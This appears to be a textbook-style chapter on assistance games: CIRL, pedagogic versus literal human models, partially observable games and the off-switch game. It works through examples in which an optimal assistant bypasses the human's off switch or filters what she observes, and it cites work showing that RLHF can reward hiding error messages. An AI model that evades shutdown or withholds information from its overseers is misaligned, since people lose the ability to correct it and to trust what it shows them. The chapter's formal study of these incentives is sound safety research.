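The equilibrium reached depends on the starting point. In the office-supplies game, starting from an expert demonstrator leads to the ordinary code and a value of 69.27. Starting from someone who makes the items she doesn't want leads to the opposite code and a value of 68.28, provided that R makes the mixed batch when she makes one of each item. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that a human who just does the task can be a focal point, since both players can work out what such a person would do and base their code on it.

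An assistant's designer has to decide how many rounds of best response to work through. R can use IRL, which is the best response to a human who just does the task, or it can go a step further and respond to a human who acts to teach it.

### What if people don't teach?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these assumptions is safer when it may be wrong. A literal human ignores R's learning, and a literal assistant plays a best response to her. A pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does. A pragmatic assistant (a "pedagogic robot" in their paper) plays a best response to the pedagogic human. In any common-payoff game,

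J(pedagogic H, pragmatic R) ≥ J(pedagogic H, literal R) ≥ J(literal H, literal R) ≥ J(literal H, pragmatic R)

The first inequality follows from the definition of the pragmatic assistant, the second from that of the pedagogic human, and the third from that of the literal assistant.

Mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher is therefore never worse than the reverse mistake. Milli and Dragan illustrate the two errors with a robot learning from a person's route whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to grass being allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to 0, which is too strong a conclusion if the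 person wasn't trying to teach.

The ranking doesn't determine which assistant to build, though, because the two mismatched pairs contain different humans and the designer chooses only the assistant. The pragmatic assistant is the better choice if it gains more with people who teach than it loses with people who don't, weighted by how common each group is. The inequalities don't show which of those amounts is larger.

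The evidence from people counts more strongly against the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan reused data from the colored-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, and had each robot guess which of eight reward functions was correct. The literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were asked to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better in simulations where the human taught as the model assumes.

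One reason may be that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of those asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped only to 90%, still above the literal robot's, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Nor does a human model that predicts behaviour better necessarily lead to better inferences. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of two goals and three actions. The first action occurs only with goal A and the third only with goal B, so R has to interpret only the second, which occurs once with A and twice with B. The model that fits all the actions better treats the second action as equally likely under both goals. The worse model makes it twice as likely under B and so assigns higher probability to the true goals overall, 4/27 compared with 1/8. (The printed figure for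 the worse model has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

But the example depends on a mistaken prior, which gives goal B probability 1/2 although B accounts for six of the nine observations. With a prior of 2/3 for B, the model that predicts better also infers better. The general warning is still reasonable when every available model is imperfect, because a model can predict many irrelevant habits correctly and still wrongly predict the few actions that distinguish one goal from another.

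Malik and colleagues found in simulations that R's assumption about H mattered much less than H's behaviour. The table shows how often the pair prepared the correct recipe out of four. In both columns, R assumes that H is perfectly rational.

| Human | R expects teaching | R expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, rational | 74% | 70% |
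| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 38% |

(The third row is in the opposite order from the one that Milli and Dragan proved, presumably because of sampling error.)

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who knew which robot expected teaching. The pragmatic robot was only marginally better overall but clearly better with five recipes, and ten participants preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests some people teach whether or not the robot expects it, but the group was small and most of them had technical backgrounds.

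### An assistant that is easier to steer

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate. In their example, a block-building game, two blocks are already stacked, and H and then R each add one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block −1.

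A literal human who wants the low shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. Let b be R's prior probability for the low shape. When a literal R sees a block at the side, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit because the formula assumes that H never makes a mistake. If b is below 1/3, the new belief is below 1/2, so R puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If H puts her block on top instead, R puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it.

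More generally, suppose H's goal has k optimal actions and the only alternative goal has m, which include all k of hers. If R's prior belief in her goal is b, then after she takes one of her optimal actions, a literal R's belief in that goal is at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is below 1.

A pragmatic R avoids this limit by working out what a pedagogic human would do. When b is below 1/3, an exact best response to the literal R doesn't determine this, because both actions earn 0 for someone who wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by having H expect some noise in R's choices. The table gives the expected reward of each action when b is 0.2 and R's noise parameter is 1.

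| H wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She should start at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. A pragmatic R who knows this can identify the goal from one action, whatever the prior. But if H expects R to be very precise, the difference in value that guides her almost vanishes. With a parameter of 10, the two actions in the first row are worth about 0.0025 and 0. A perfectly rational human would still act on that difference, but a real person might not notice it.

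The same game also shows what is at stake in Milli and Dragan's argument. With b at 0.2 and no noise in R's actual choices, the expected rewards are:

| | Literal R | Pragmatic R |
|---|---|---|
| H doesn't teach | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| H teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic R does worse with a literal human because, when she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side half the time, and R then builds the low one. The pragmatic R is still the better choice on average if more than half of people teach. If b were 0.1, more than 78% would have to teach.

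These averages leave out what happens when a person notices that something is wrong. With the pragmatic R, someone who keeps getting the low shape by mistake can learn to start on top, and will then always get the tall one. With the literal R, someone who wants the low shape has no similar fix to learn. This supports Lazarski and Fisac's claim about control, though they tested it only in calculations and simulations.

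They also give conditions under which one round of best responses, starting from a literal human, reaches the joint optimum:

- Each goal has its own set of best actions for the pedagogic human, and no action is in the sets of two goals.
- These actions cost nothing, meaning that the pair can still earn as much as if R had known the goal from the start.

Under these conditions, R learns the goal from H's first action, and the pair earns the full-information value for every θ. No pair of policies can earn more, so this one is jointly optimal and therefore an equilibrium. Given the values for a fully informed team, checking the conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|.

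The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The office-supplies game meets neither, but one round of best responses still finds the optimum. H has only three choices for infinitely many values of θ, and sometimes gives up a little reward to signal. In the game with four goals and two buttons, a single press can't identify the goal, so H needs a code that takes more than one step.

### Training against a model of real people

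The AssistanceZero assistant for Minecraft is a recent example of a best response to a fixed human model. To choose that model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. They compared eight models, three of which are shown in the table. For each one, the table gives the error in predicting people who played alone (cross-entropy, where lower is better) and the share of a house that the model finished by itself in five minutes.

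| Human model | Prediction error | House finished |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | | 42% |

The planner built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of the two. They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the others, and the combined models seemed to produce the best assistants.

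In a study with human players, the final assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break, compared with building alone. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

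If players make corrections for a helper's benefit, the recordings include those corrections and the assistant can learn what they mean. But the model, like any fitted policy, can't predict how people would adapt to this particular assistant, so the best result that training against the model can find may be well below the joint optimum.

### Which concept to use

The joint optimum is the right concept for an upper bound, or for two machines that run policies from the same designer. It also shows which kinds of teaching would be worth encouraging. For an assistant that must work immediately with people it hasn't met, a best response to a well-tested human model is better, because it doesn't rely on H knowing her part of a joint plan. If the same people will use the assistant for years, how they adapt to it also matters, and the designer should check how much they could gain by learning its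 policy.

| Question | Concept | Sign that it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the pair earn at best? | Joint optimum | The result is a forecast for users who have never heard of the plan |
| Could either player gain by changing alone? | Nash equilibrium | The conclusion holds in one equilibrium but not in others |
| Which policy should R announce? | Optimal commitment | Users act the same whatever R announces |
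| How would R and a noisy human who teaches behave together? | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium | People's actions fit a literal model better |
| How should R help people as they are? | Best response to a fitted model | The model's predictions get worse once people start using the assistant |

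## When neither player sees the whole world: partially observable assistance games

In a CIRL game, H knows everything that R knows, and θ as well. But many assistants know things about the world that their users don't. A chatbot that searches the web, for example, reads whole pages and shows the user only a summary. A partially observable assistance game (POAG) lets each player see things that the other can't. Shah and colleagues' 2020 definition of an assistance game already allowed this, but Emmons and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper did not study the consequences.

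### The definition

A POAG is the CIRL tuple with a set of observations for each player and an observation function:

M = (S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω^H, Ω^R}, O, P₀, γ)

Ω^H and Ω^R are the sets of observations that H and R can make. O(o^H, o^R | s′, a^H, a^R) is the probability that H observes o^H and R observes o^R after their actions a^H and a^R have led to state s′. O is a joint distribution because the two observations may be correlated even when the state is fixed, for instance if both players read the same noisy sensor.

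Each policy takes only that player's own past observations and actions, and H's also takes θ:

π^H : (Ω^H × A^H)* × Θ → A^H

π^R : (Ω^R × A^R)* → A^R

Emmons and colleagues (who write A for the assistant) also let H randomize. Their printed type for π^H omits θ, although they say that only H observes θ. Making θ a separate input to π^H is safest, because in their definition the first observation arrives only after the first action. For the same reason, if the players should see anything before they act, as they see s₀ in a CIRL game, the modeller has to add an opening step in which actions have no effect.

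After that opening step, a CIRL game is the special case in which both players always observe s′, a^H and a^R. In other POAGs, a player sees the other's action only to the extent that O reveals it.

### What the assistant's private information changes

In the base case, H can work out R's belief about θ from their shared history, as Lazarski and Fisac note. In a POAG, R's belief also depends on observations that H hasn't seen. Each player needs a belief about what the other believes. The imagined coordinator now has to track both players' private observations as well as the state and θ.

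Solving a POAG is as hard as solving a general two-player Dec-POMDP. Every POAG is a Dec-POMDP whose state is (s, θ), and any two-player Dec-POMDP is a POAG in which Θ has only one value. Finding a jointly optimal pair of policies is therefore NEXP-hard, even when R knows exactly what H wants. Emmons and colleagues note that if the players could share all their private information, the game would become a POMDP, which is probably easier to solve.

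Emmons and colleagues say the assistant R in a POAG has *no private information* if some function f satisfies f(o^H) = o^R for every pair of observations that can occur together, so H can always tell what R has observed. CIRL games meet this condition. H may still have private observations, so the condition alone doesn't make the coordinator's problem small again.

The other way to remove private information is to let the players talk. For any POAG, Emmons and colleagues define a variant that adds a communication channel from H to R. At each step, H chooses a message along with her action, and R receives it unchanged with its next observation. Messages have no direct effect on the reward or anything else in the game. Channels from R to H, or in both directions, work the same way.

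The channel needs at least as many messages as the sender has possible observations. (The printed formula for the channel from H to R uses the number of R's observations, but the accompanying text correctly uses the number of H's.) If H must also convey θ in the same message, the channel needs a message for each combination of θ and observation. A message arrives one step after the sender chooses it, which may be too late for a decision the receiver has to make immediately.

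### When the human's beliefs are calibrated

A human H who sees only part of the world has to rely on what her assistant R does and shows her. Her beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that H can form calibrated beliefs about the state if R's policy is fixed and she knows both that policy and the game.

The proof treats R as part of H's environment, reversing their roles in the assistance POMDP. The hidden state consists of all the world states so far, everything R has observed and R's last action. R's policy gives the probability of its next action, so H can update her belief by Bayes' rule as in any POMDP.

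Suppose R can see the oven and H can't. The cake is ready with probability 1/2, and R can ring a bell. H hears nothing.

| R's policy | Probability that the cake is ready, given silence |
|---|---|
| Ring whenever it is ready | 0 |
| Ring 80% of the time when it is ready | 1/6 |
| Never ring | 1/2 |

If R follows the second policy and H thinks it follows the first, she will be certain that the cake isn't ready and be wrong one time in six. She doesn't need to know R's policy exactly, because a calibrated prior over R's possible policies is enough. If R changes its policy between games, she can keep track of it if she knows its initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

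These conditions are sufficient for an ideal reasoner. Few users know a large neural network's policy or have a calibrated prior over the alternatives, so the result doesn't imply that their beliefs will be accurate in practice.

### Human feedback as a game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of training AI assistants, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Emmons and colleagues write it as a POAG as follows:

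- θ determines the shared reward, and only H knows it.
- R tries out trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
- H observes them in pairs, and her only action is to choose one of the two.
- R observes her choices, estimates the reward function from them and adopts a policy that maximizes the estimate.

RLHF is one policy that R could follow in the game, just as IRL followed by planning is one policy in an apprenticeship game. It is not guaranteed to be part of an optimal pair of policies. Emmons and colleagues cite work by Lang and colleagues in which RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages, because a person who doesn't see an error may give better feedback. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a UC Berkeley dissertation, uses POAGs to study such deceptive failures.

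An optimal pair can do the opposite. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, R installs CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards, on a remote machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. R can turn logging on first, which lets H see whether the installation worked. H then decides whether to run an experiment, worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't.

Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so H doesn't run it and the pair gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, so the pair gets 0.5 on average. R should therefore turn logging on, even though this will reveal a failure half the time. The example contains no uncertainty about θ. R reveals errors because its payoff depends on how the experiment turns out, not on how H rates the installation.

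### The off-switch game

The best-studied example of how private information changes an assistance game concerns whether an assistant lets a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, began with a version in which H knows everything R does. R faces the choice described earlier between acting, switching itself off and waiting for permission. With U for the value of the action to H, which only she knows, the payoffs are:

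| R's choice | Payoff if H would allow the action | Payoff if H would switch R off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational H allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of an assistant, R, that can book an expensive hotel for its user, H. Under R's beliefs, the booking's value to H is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If R asks first, H agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

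For a rational H, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options as

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

The first term is what R gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. For the hotel, the first is 18 and the second is 20 × 0.4 = 8, so Δ is 8. Neither term can be negative, which proves the theorem that R never loses by waiting for a rational H.

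The result depends on H's decision being informative. If she tossed a coin to decide, waiting would be worth only 5, halfway between the values of booking and doing nothing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models R as estimating H's utilities from a signal she sends. It finds, as the original paper did, that R never disables the switch if H is fully rational.

Neth objects that even with a rational human, R may have reason not to defer. The theorem assumes that R maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and learns H's actual preference from her answer. The last assumption matters most when R is already confident. Suppose R is equally likely to mishear "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes", and must follow what it hears. The last column of the table shows how often R can mishear her before acting at once becomes better than deferring.

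| R's belief about U | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making R less certain than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes R less useful, and that the loss grows when R has more actions to choose from.

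### An off switch with private information on both sides

In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that H may have information about the world that R lacks, which is a further reason for an off switch. The reverse case is harder. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version in which R may know things that H doesn't:

1. Chance draws a state, and each player makes a private observation.
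2. R acts, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If R waits, H allows the action or switches R off.
4. Both receive a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

H's preferences count as part of the state, and she observes them. Asking her is free, and both players know the rules.

In their main example, H wants R to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. R has code that works on only one of the versions, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

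| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| H has 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| H has 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose R always waits. If H has version 1.0, she should refuse, because the code is as likely to crash her computer as to work. If she has 2.0, she should agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

R does better if it runs code for 1.0 at once and waits only when the code is for 2.0. With H's policy unchanged, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues prove is optimal. So even with a perfectly rational human, a shared payoff and no uncertainty about preferences, the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch. R bypasses H because she doesn't know which version the code is for and would refuse some code that works.

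Under the optimal policies, H can infer from R's decision to wait that the code is for 2.0. But the result doesn't depend on this inference. A person who didn't make it would also refuse with 1.0 and agree with 2.0, and R's best response to her would be the same.

Garber and colleagues also generalize the original theorem. They call R's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state beyond what H has observed. R can still have private information when its observations are redundant. For example, if H reads a thermometer aloud to R over a noisy line, she can't tell exactly what R heard, but R knows nothing about the temperature that she doesn't. There is an optimal policy pair in which R always waits if R's observations are redundant, and one in which R never waits if H's are.

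Between these extremes, giving H more information can make R wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, the payoffs are:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| H has 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| H has 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| H has 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If H sees only the first digit of her version number, R should always wait, and she should agree only if she has 2.0. The average payoff is 6/6 = 1. If she sees the full number, R should run code A at once and wait with code B, and she should agree unless she has 1.0. The average payoff is 8/6, or about 1.33. Waiting with both kinds of code would average at most 7/6, or about 1.17.

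### A limited channel

If R could tell H which code it has, it could always wait, and the two would earn the maximum of 2 in the file-deletion game. In general, if R can send H everything it observes before either acts, there is an optimal policy pair in which R always defers. This does not imply that every channel from R to H would increase deference.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, a longer version of the same paper, give an example meant to show that a limited channel can reduce it. In the example as printed, always waiting ties with the policy they call optimal when there are two messages. Changing three of the payoffs removes the tie. In the corrected game below, R observes x, y or z, and H observes a number from 1 to 4. The game is rescaled so that all 12 combinations are equally likely. Each entry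 is the payoff if the action goes ahead.

| H observes | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, R should always wait, and H should allow the action only if she observes 4. Suppose R can send one of two messages before it acts. It matters most that H can tell whether R observed x or y, since confusing them can mean a loss of 10, so R uses one message for each. This leaves no message for z, where the worst outcome is only −2, so R acts at once if it observes z. If R also waited after observing z, it would have to send the same message for z as for x or y, and the average payoff would be at most 38/12, or about 3.17.

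| Messages R can choose from | When R waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 2.50 |
| Two | If it observes x or y | 3.25 |
| Three | Always | 3.58 |

Deference falls from 100% to 67% and then returns to 100%, while the payoff rises each time. Adding messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the players can ignore them. Making z more likely and scaling the payoffs to compensate can make deference with two messages arbitrarily rare.

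### Why private information has this effect

The payoff tables show the general reason. A pair of policies determines the cells in which the action goes ahead. If R acts at once in a column, the action goes ahead in every cell of that column, and if R switches itself off, it goes ahead in none of them. If R waits, H chooses the rows in which the action goes ahead, but she must choose the same rows for every column in which R waits, because she can't tell those columns apart.

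In the original off-switch game, R has no private observation, so there is only one column. H can choose exactly the rows with positive payoffs, and R loses nothing by waiting. With several columns, if R always waits, H may apply one rule to columns that need different rules. R may do better by deciding one column itself so that H's rule doesn't have to cover it, even though R doesn't know the row.

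New information or a new message gives the players more sets of cells to choose from. They can then choose a better set, but R won't necessarily wait more often as a result. In the variant with three versions, seeing the full number lets H and R run the code in every case except the one worth −5, but only if R doesn't wait with code A.

Finding the best pair of policies can also be hard. Garber and colleagues show that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, even though the game lasts only one round. If H ignores what R's waiting reveals, computing her policy and R's best response takes polynomial time.

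If the payoff in the model is exactly what H cares about, an optimal assistant bypasses her only when doing so is better for her on average. Garber and colleagues still think designers should consider these incentives, because a payoff function may capture only part of what a person wants. An assistant that bypasses the off switch to maximize an incomplete payoff also prevents H from stopping it for reasons the payoff leaves out.

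## When an optimal assistant limits what the human observes

An optimal assistant R sometimes hides information from the human H, even though they share a payoff. Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference and describe three incentives for it. R may interfere to convey something it knows and can communicate only by changing what H sees, to find out what H wants, or because H may make worse decisions when she sees more.

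### Comparing signals

To say that an action hides something from H, we need a way to compare what she sees with what she could have seen. Emmons and colleagues use a comparison that David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. Let P(o | s) be the probability that H observes o when the state is s. A second signal P̂ is at most as informative as P if some F satisfies

P̂(ô | s) = Σ F(ô | o) P(o | s)

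for every state s, where the sum runs over o and F(ô | o) is the probability of replacing o with ô. Because F does not depend on s, someone who sees only o can produce ô from it. The usual name for such a replacement is garbling.

In the tiger problem, listening can be 85% or 65% accurate. A listener with 85% accuracy can imitate one with 65% accuracy by flipping each report with probability 2/7, because 5/7 × 0.85 + 2/7 × 0.15 = 0.65. She can do this without knowing where the tiger is. Random flipping can't raise 65% accuracy to 85%, so the 85% signal is strictly more informative.

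Blackwell's theorem states that signal A is a garbling of signal B exactly when an optimal decision-maker does at least as well with B as with A in every decision problem (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, *Multi-agent decision making*, 2026). This gives only a partial order on signals (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). For example, a temperature forecast and a rain forecast are each better for some decisions, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

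### Interfering actions

An action of R's is observation-interfering if R has another action that

- has the same effect on the state and on immediate rewards, and
- gives H a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever H does.

The first condition excludes cases in which R gives H less information because it is doing something useful. A policy interferes at the action level if it ever takes an interfering action with positive probability.

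The definition doesn't account for what H already knows, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. If H has seen which version of Linux a machine runs, hiding the version number afterward counts as interference, even though she loses no information. The definition can also miss real interference. If R can show only one message and chooses the Linux version H already knows over something new and useful, this doesn't count as interference, because neither message is a garbling of the other. A definition without these flaws would have to refer to R's beliefs about H's past observations.

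### When the assistant has no private information

In the CUDA installation example, leaving logging off is an interfering action because the installation goes the same way with or without logging, but H sees nothing when it is off. The optimal assistant turns logging on, which raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5.

This example is an instance of a theorem. If R has no private information, so that H can always tell what R has observed, then some optimal policy pair has no interference at the action level. The proof starts from any optimal pair in which R interferes and changes it in two steps:

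1. R takes the more informative action instead.
2. H garbles the new observation herself, using F, and then acts as she would have acted before.

The pair earns the same reward as in the original plan. H knows when to apply F because she knows R's policy and everything R has observed. If F is random, she also has to remember her earlier random draws, but a lemma shows that an ordinary policy without this memory can produce the same behaviour.

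The theorem needs the two actions being compared to have the same effect on R's own observations, a condition that the printed definition of interference leaves out. Suppose R can either consult a rough gauge that both players see or have an accurate reading sent to H alone, and must then act without hearing from H. R should consult the gauge, but this counts as interference under the printed definition because the other action would have given H more information.

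### Hiding what won't work

R's private information changes the result. Suppose H has asked her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available and some are compatible with her other software. R knows which are compatible but not which are available, and it can remove any versions from the list before H sees it. H then picks one. The reward is 1 if her choice is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. At least one version is always both, and all combinations that meet this condition are equally likely.

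If R removes nothing, H can only pick an available version at random, and her choice works about 53% of the time. If R removes every incompatible version, any version she sees will work, so the reward is always 1.

Each removal is an interfering action. H could cross version 3 off the full list herself without knowing anything about compatibility, so the list R leaves after removing version 3 is a garbling of the full list. The only policy that never interferes is to remove nothing. That policy isn't optimal, so every optimal policy pair in this game interferes at the action level.

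H doesn't need to know that R is filtering the list. She "observes naively", which Emmons and colleagues define as playing a best response to some assistant that never takes interfering actions. Here she chooses from the versions she sees.

The incentive disappears if R can send H messages. R can then leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible, and she can combine the two. Emmons and colleagues prove that any POAG with a free and sufficiently large channel from R to H has an optimal policy pair in which R does not interfere at the action level and H observes naively.

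They doubt that this settles the matter in practice. The theorem ignores the time and effort of reading messages, and assumes that H can reliably understand and act on what R sends. So a filtered list may still be better even when R can send text messages, because it is shorter than the full list and needs no explanation.

### From single actions to whole policies

When R removes a version from the list, H can gain information as well as lose it if she knows R's policy. Suppose versions 1, 2 and 4 are available and versions 2, 3 and 4 are compatible. The filtered list shows 2 and 4. H learns that both will work, which she couldn't have learned from the full list, but she doesn't learn that version 1 is available. Neither list is a garbling of the other once she takes the policy into account.

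This is the idea behind interference at the policy level. A policy interferes in this sense if, at some step, R could use another rule for choosing its action that has the same effect on the state and rewards but gives H a more informative signal, with H knowing which rule R uses. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the filter interferes at the action level but not at the policy level. (Strictly, R could tell H slightly more. The filtered list is never empty, so R could show an empty list to mean that only version 1 is compatible.)

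The two notions can also differ in the other direction. Suppose R knows that a door is locked, and H would see any attempt to open it. Trying the handle changes nothing in the world but shows H that the door is locked. Not trying it can therefore count as interference at the policy level, even though R hasn't tampered with anything H sees.

In a more extreme example, H sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. R has better information about the weather and can overwrite the number. Each overwriting action, considered alone, is interference because it replaces a real measurement with a fixed number. But if R always writes its own temperature estimate, and H knows this, she learns more than she would from the original number.

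Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal policy pair never interferes at the policy level. In the proof, H again garbles a more informative signal herself. But R may have infinitely many policies, so there could always be a still more informative one. To rule this out, they consider all of R's rules at a given step that belong to some optimal pair, and pick the one that leaves H with the least uncertainty about the state on average, as measured by entropy. A more informative rule would leave her with even less uncertainty, so no optimal pair can contain one.

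This theorem also has to be read more strictly than it is printed, because H's observations may help her predict R as well as learn about the state. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R's private observation of it is right 80% of the time. R can pass its observation to H or show her a separate sensor that is right 90% of the time. Both players must then name the state simultaneously, and they earn 1 only if both are right.

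| What R shows H | Chance that both are right |
|---|---|
| Its own observation | 0.8 |
| The better sensor | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

R is never right more than 80% of the time, so passing on its observation is optimal. No policy that uses the sensor does as well, even though the sensor is more informative about the state. The counterexample no longer applies to the theorem if we count R's past observations as part of the state, because H's garbling then has to reproduce the connection between what she sees and what R has seen.

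The policy-level notion also assumes that H knows the policy. Guo and Spiess (2026) show in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that this assumption can matter a lot. In their model, an algorithm with the same goal as a human chooses which facts about a case to show her. A "sophisticated" human takes into account why the algorithm chose those facts, while a "naive" one considers only the facts themselves.

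In one of their examples, the first of two numbers is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 or some odd number, such as 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one of the numbers. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader can always work out the other number. For instance, if she sees that the first number is 0, the sum must be odd, so the second is 9. A naive reader guesses the average of the hidden number's two possible values, and her expected squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the second number, her error would be only 0.25. The compatibility filter doesn't have this weakness, because even a naive reader of the filtered list makes the right choice.

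### Learning what the human wants

The second incentive concerns information that only H has. In the example by Emmons and colleagues, H chooses one of two computers (nodes) in a cluster to run a job. A node may be optimized for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a CPU may be made by Intel or AMD. R sees which node she chooses. Later, R must choose a GPU or CPU node for another of her jobs, which is worth 10 if the choice matches her preference and 0 otherwise.

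Suppose both nodes available now are CPU nodes, one from each maker. The one she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If she picks her favourite, R learns which maker she likes but not whether she prefers GPUs. R can instead make one of the two look like a GPU node. Her choice then reveals whether she prefers GPUs, which R needs to know, but she may end up with the node she values at 0.

The table gives the expected rewards if all her preferences are equally likely and independent.

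| | Job now | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R shows the real nodes, and H picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| R makes one node look like a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| R shows the real nodes, and H's choice is a code for "GPU" or "CPU" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| R shows the real nodes, and H can also send a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If the later job were worth w instead of 10, disguising a node would be better than showing a naive human the real ones whenever w is above 1.

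The third row shows why this example is consistent with the theorem about assistants without private information. An optimal pair without interference exists, but in it H picks the first node if she likes GPUs and the second if she likes CPUs, whichever maker she prefers. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible because she and R would have to agree in advance on what each choice means. They say that H "acts naively" if she picks the option with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect the state of the world. In this game, every optimal pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels.

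In this example, a channel from R to H alone doesn't help. R could use it to ask its question, but a naive human could still answer only through her choice of node. With free channels in both directions, some optimal pair has a naive human and no interference at either level. H's messages alone are enough here, but in games where R also has something to tell H, the channel from R to H removes the first incentive.

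R could instead ask H before every decision. Emmons and colleagues agree that this is reasonable for a single decision, but they have in mind assistants that make many, where constant questions would be a burden. Even then, one answer to a general question might cover many later decisions. R's incentive to limit what H observes is therefore strongest when H can't easily state her preference or R can't easily understand her answer.

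### When more information leads to more mistakes

The third incentive can arise even if neither player has private information. Suppose H has to run a command with one of two flags. The better flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. R can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. The summary is a garbling of the manual, but either one gives H enough information to choose the better flag.

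Suppose H follows the exp(βQ) model with β = 1. With the manual, half the time she chooses between 7 and 0, and half the time between 1 and 0. Her expected reward is

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.497 + 0.366 ≈ 3.86

With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average, so she always chooses between 4 and 0. Her expected reward is

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

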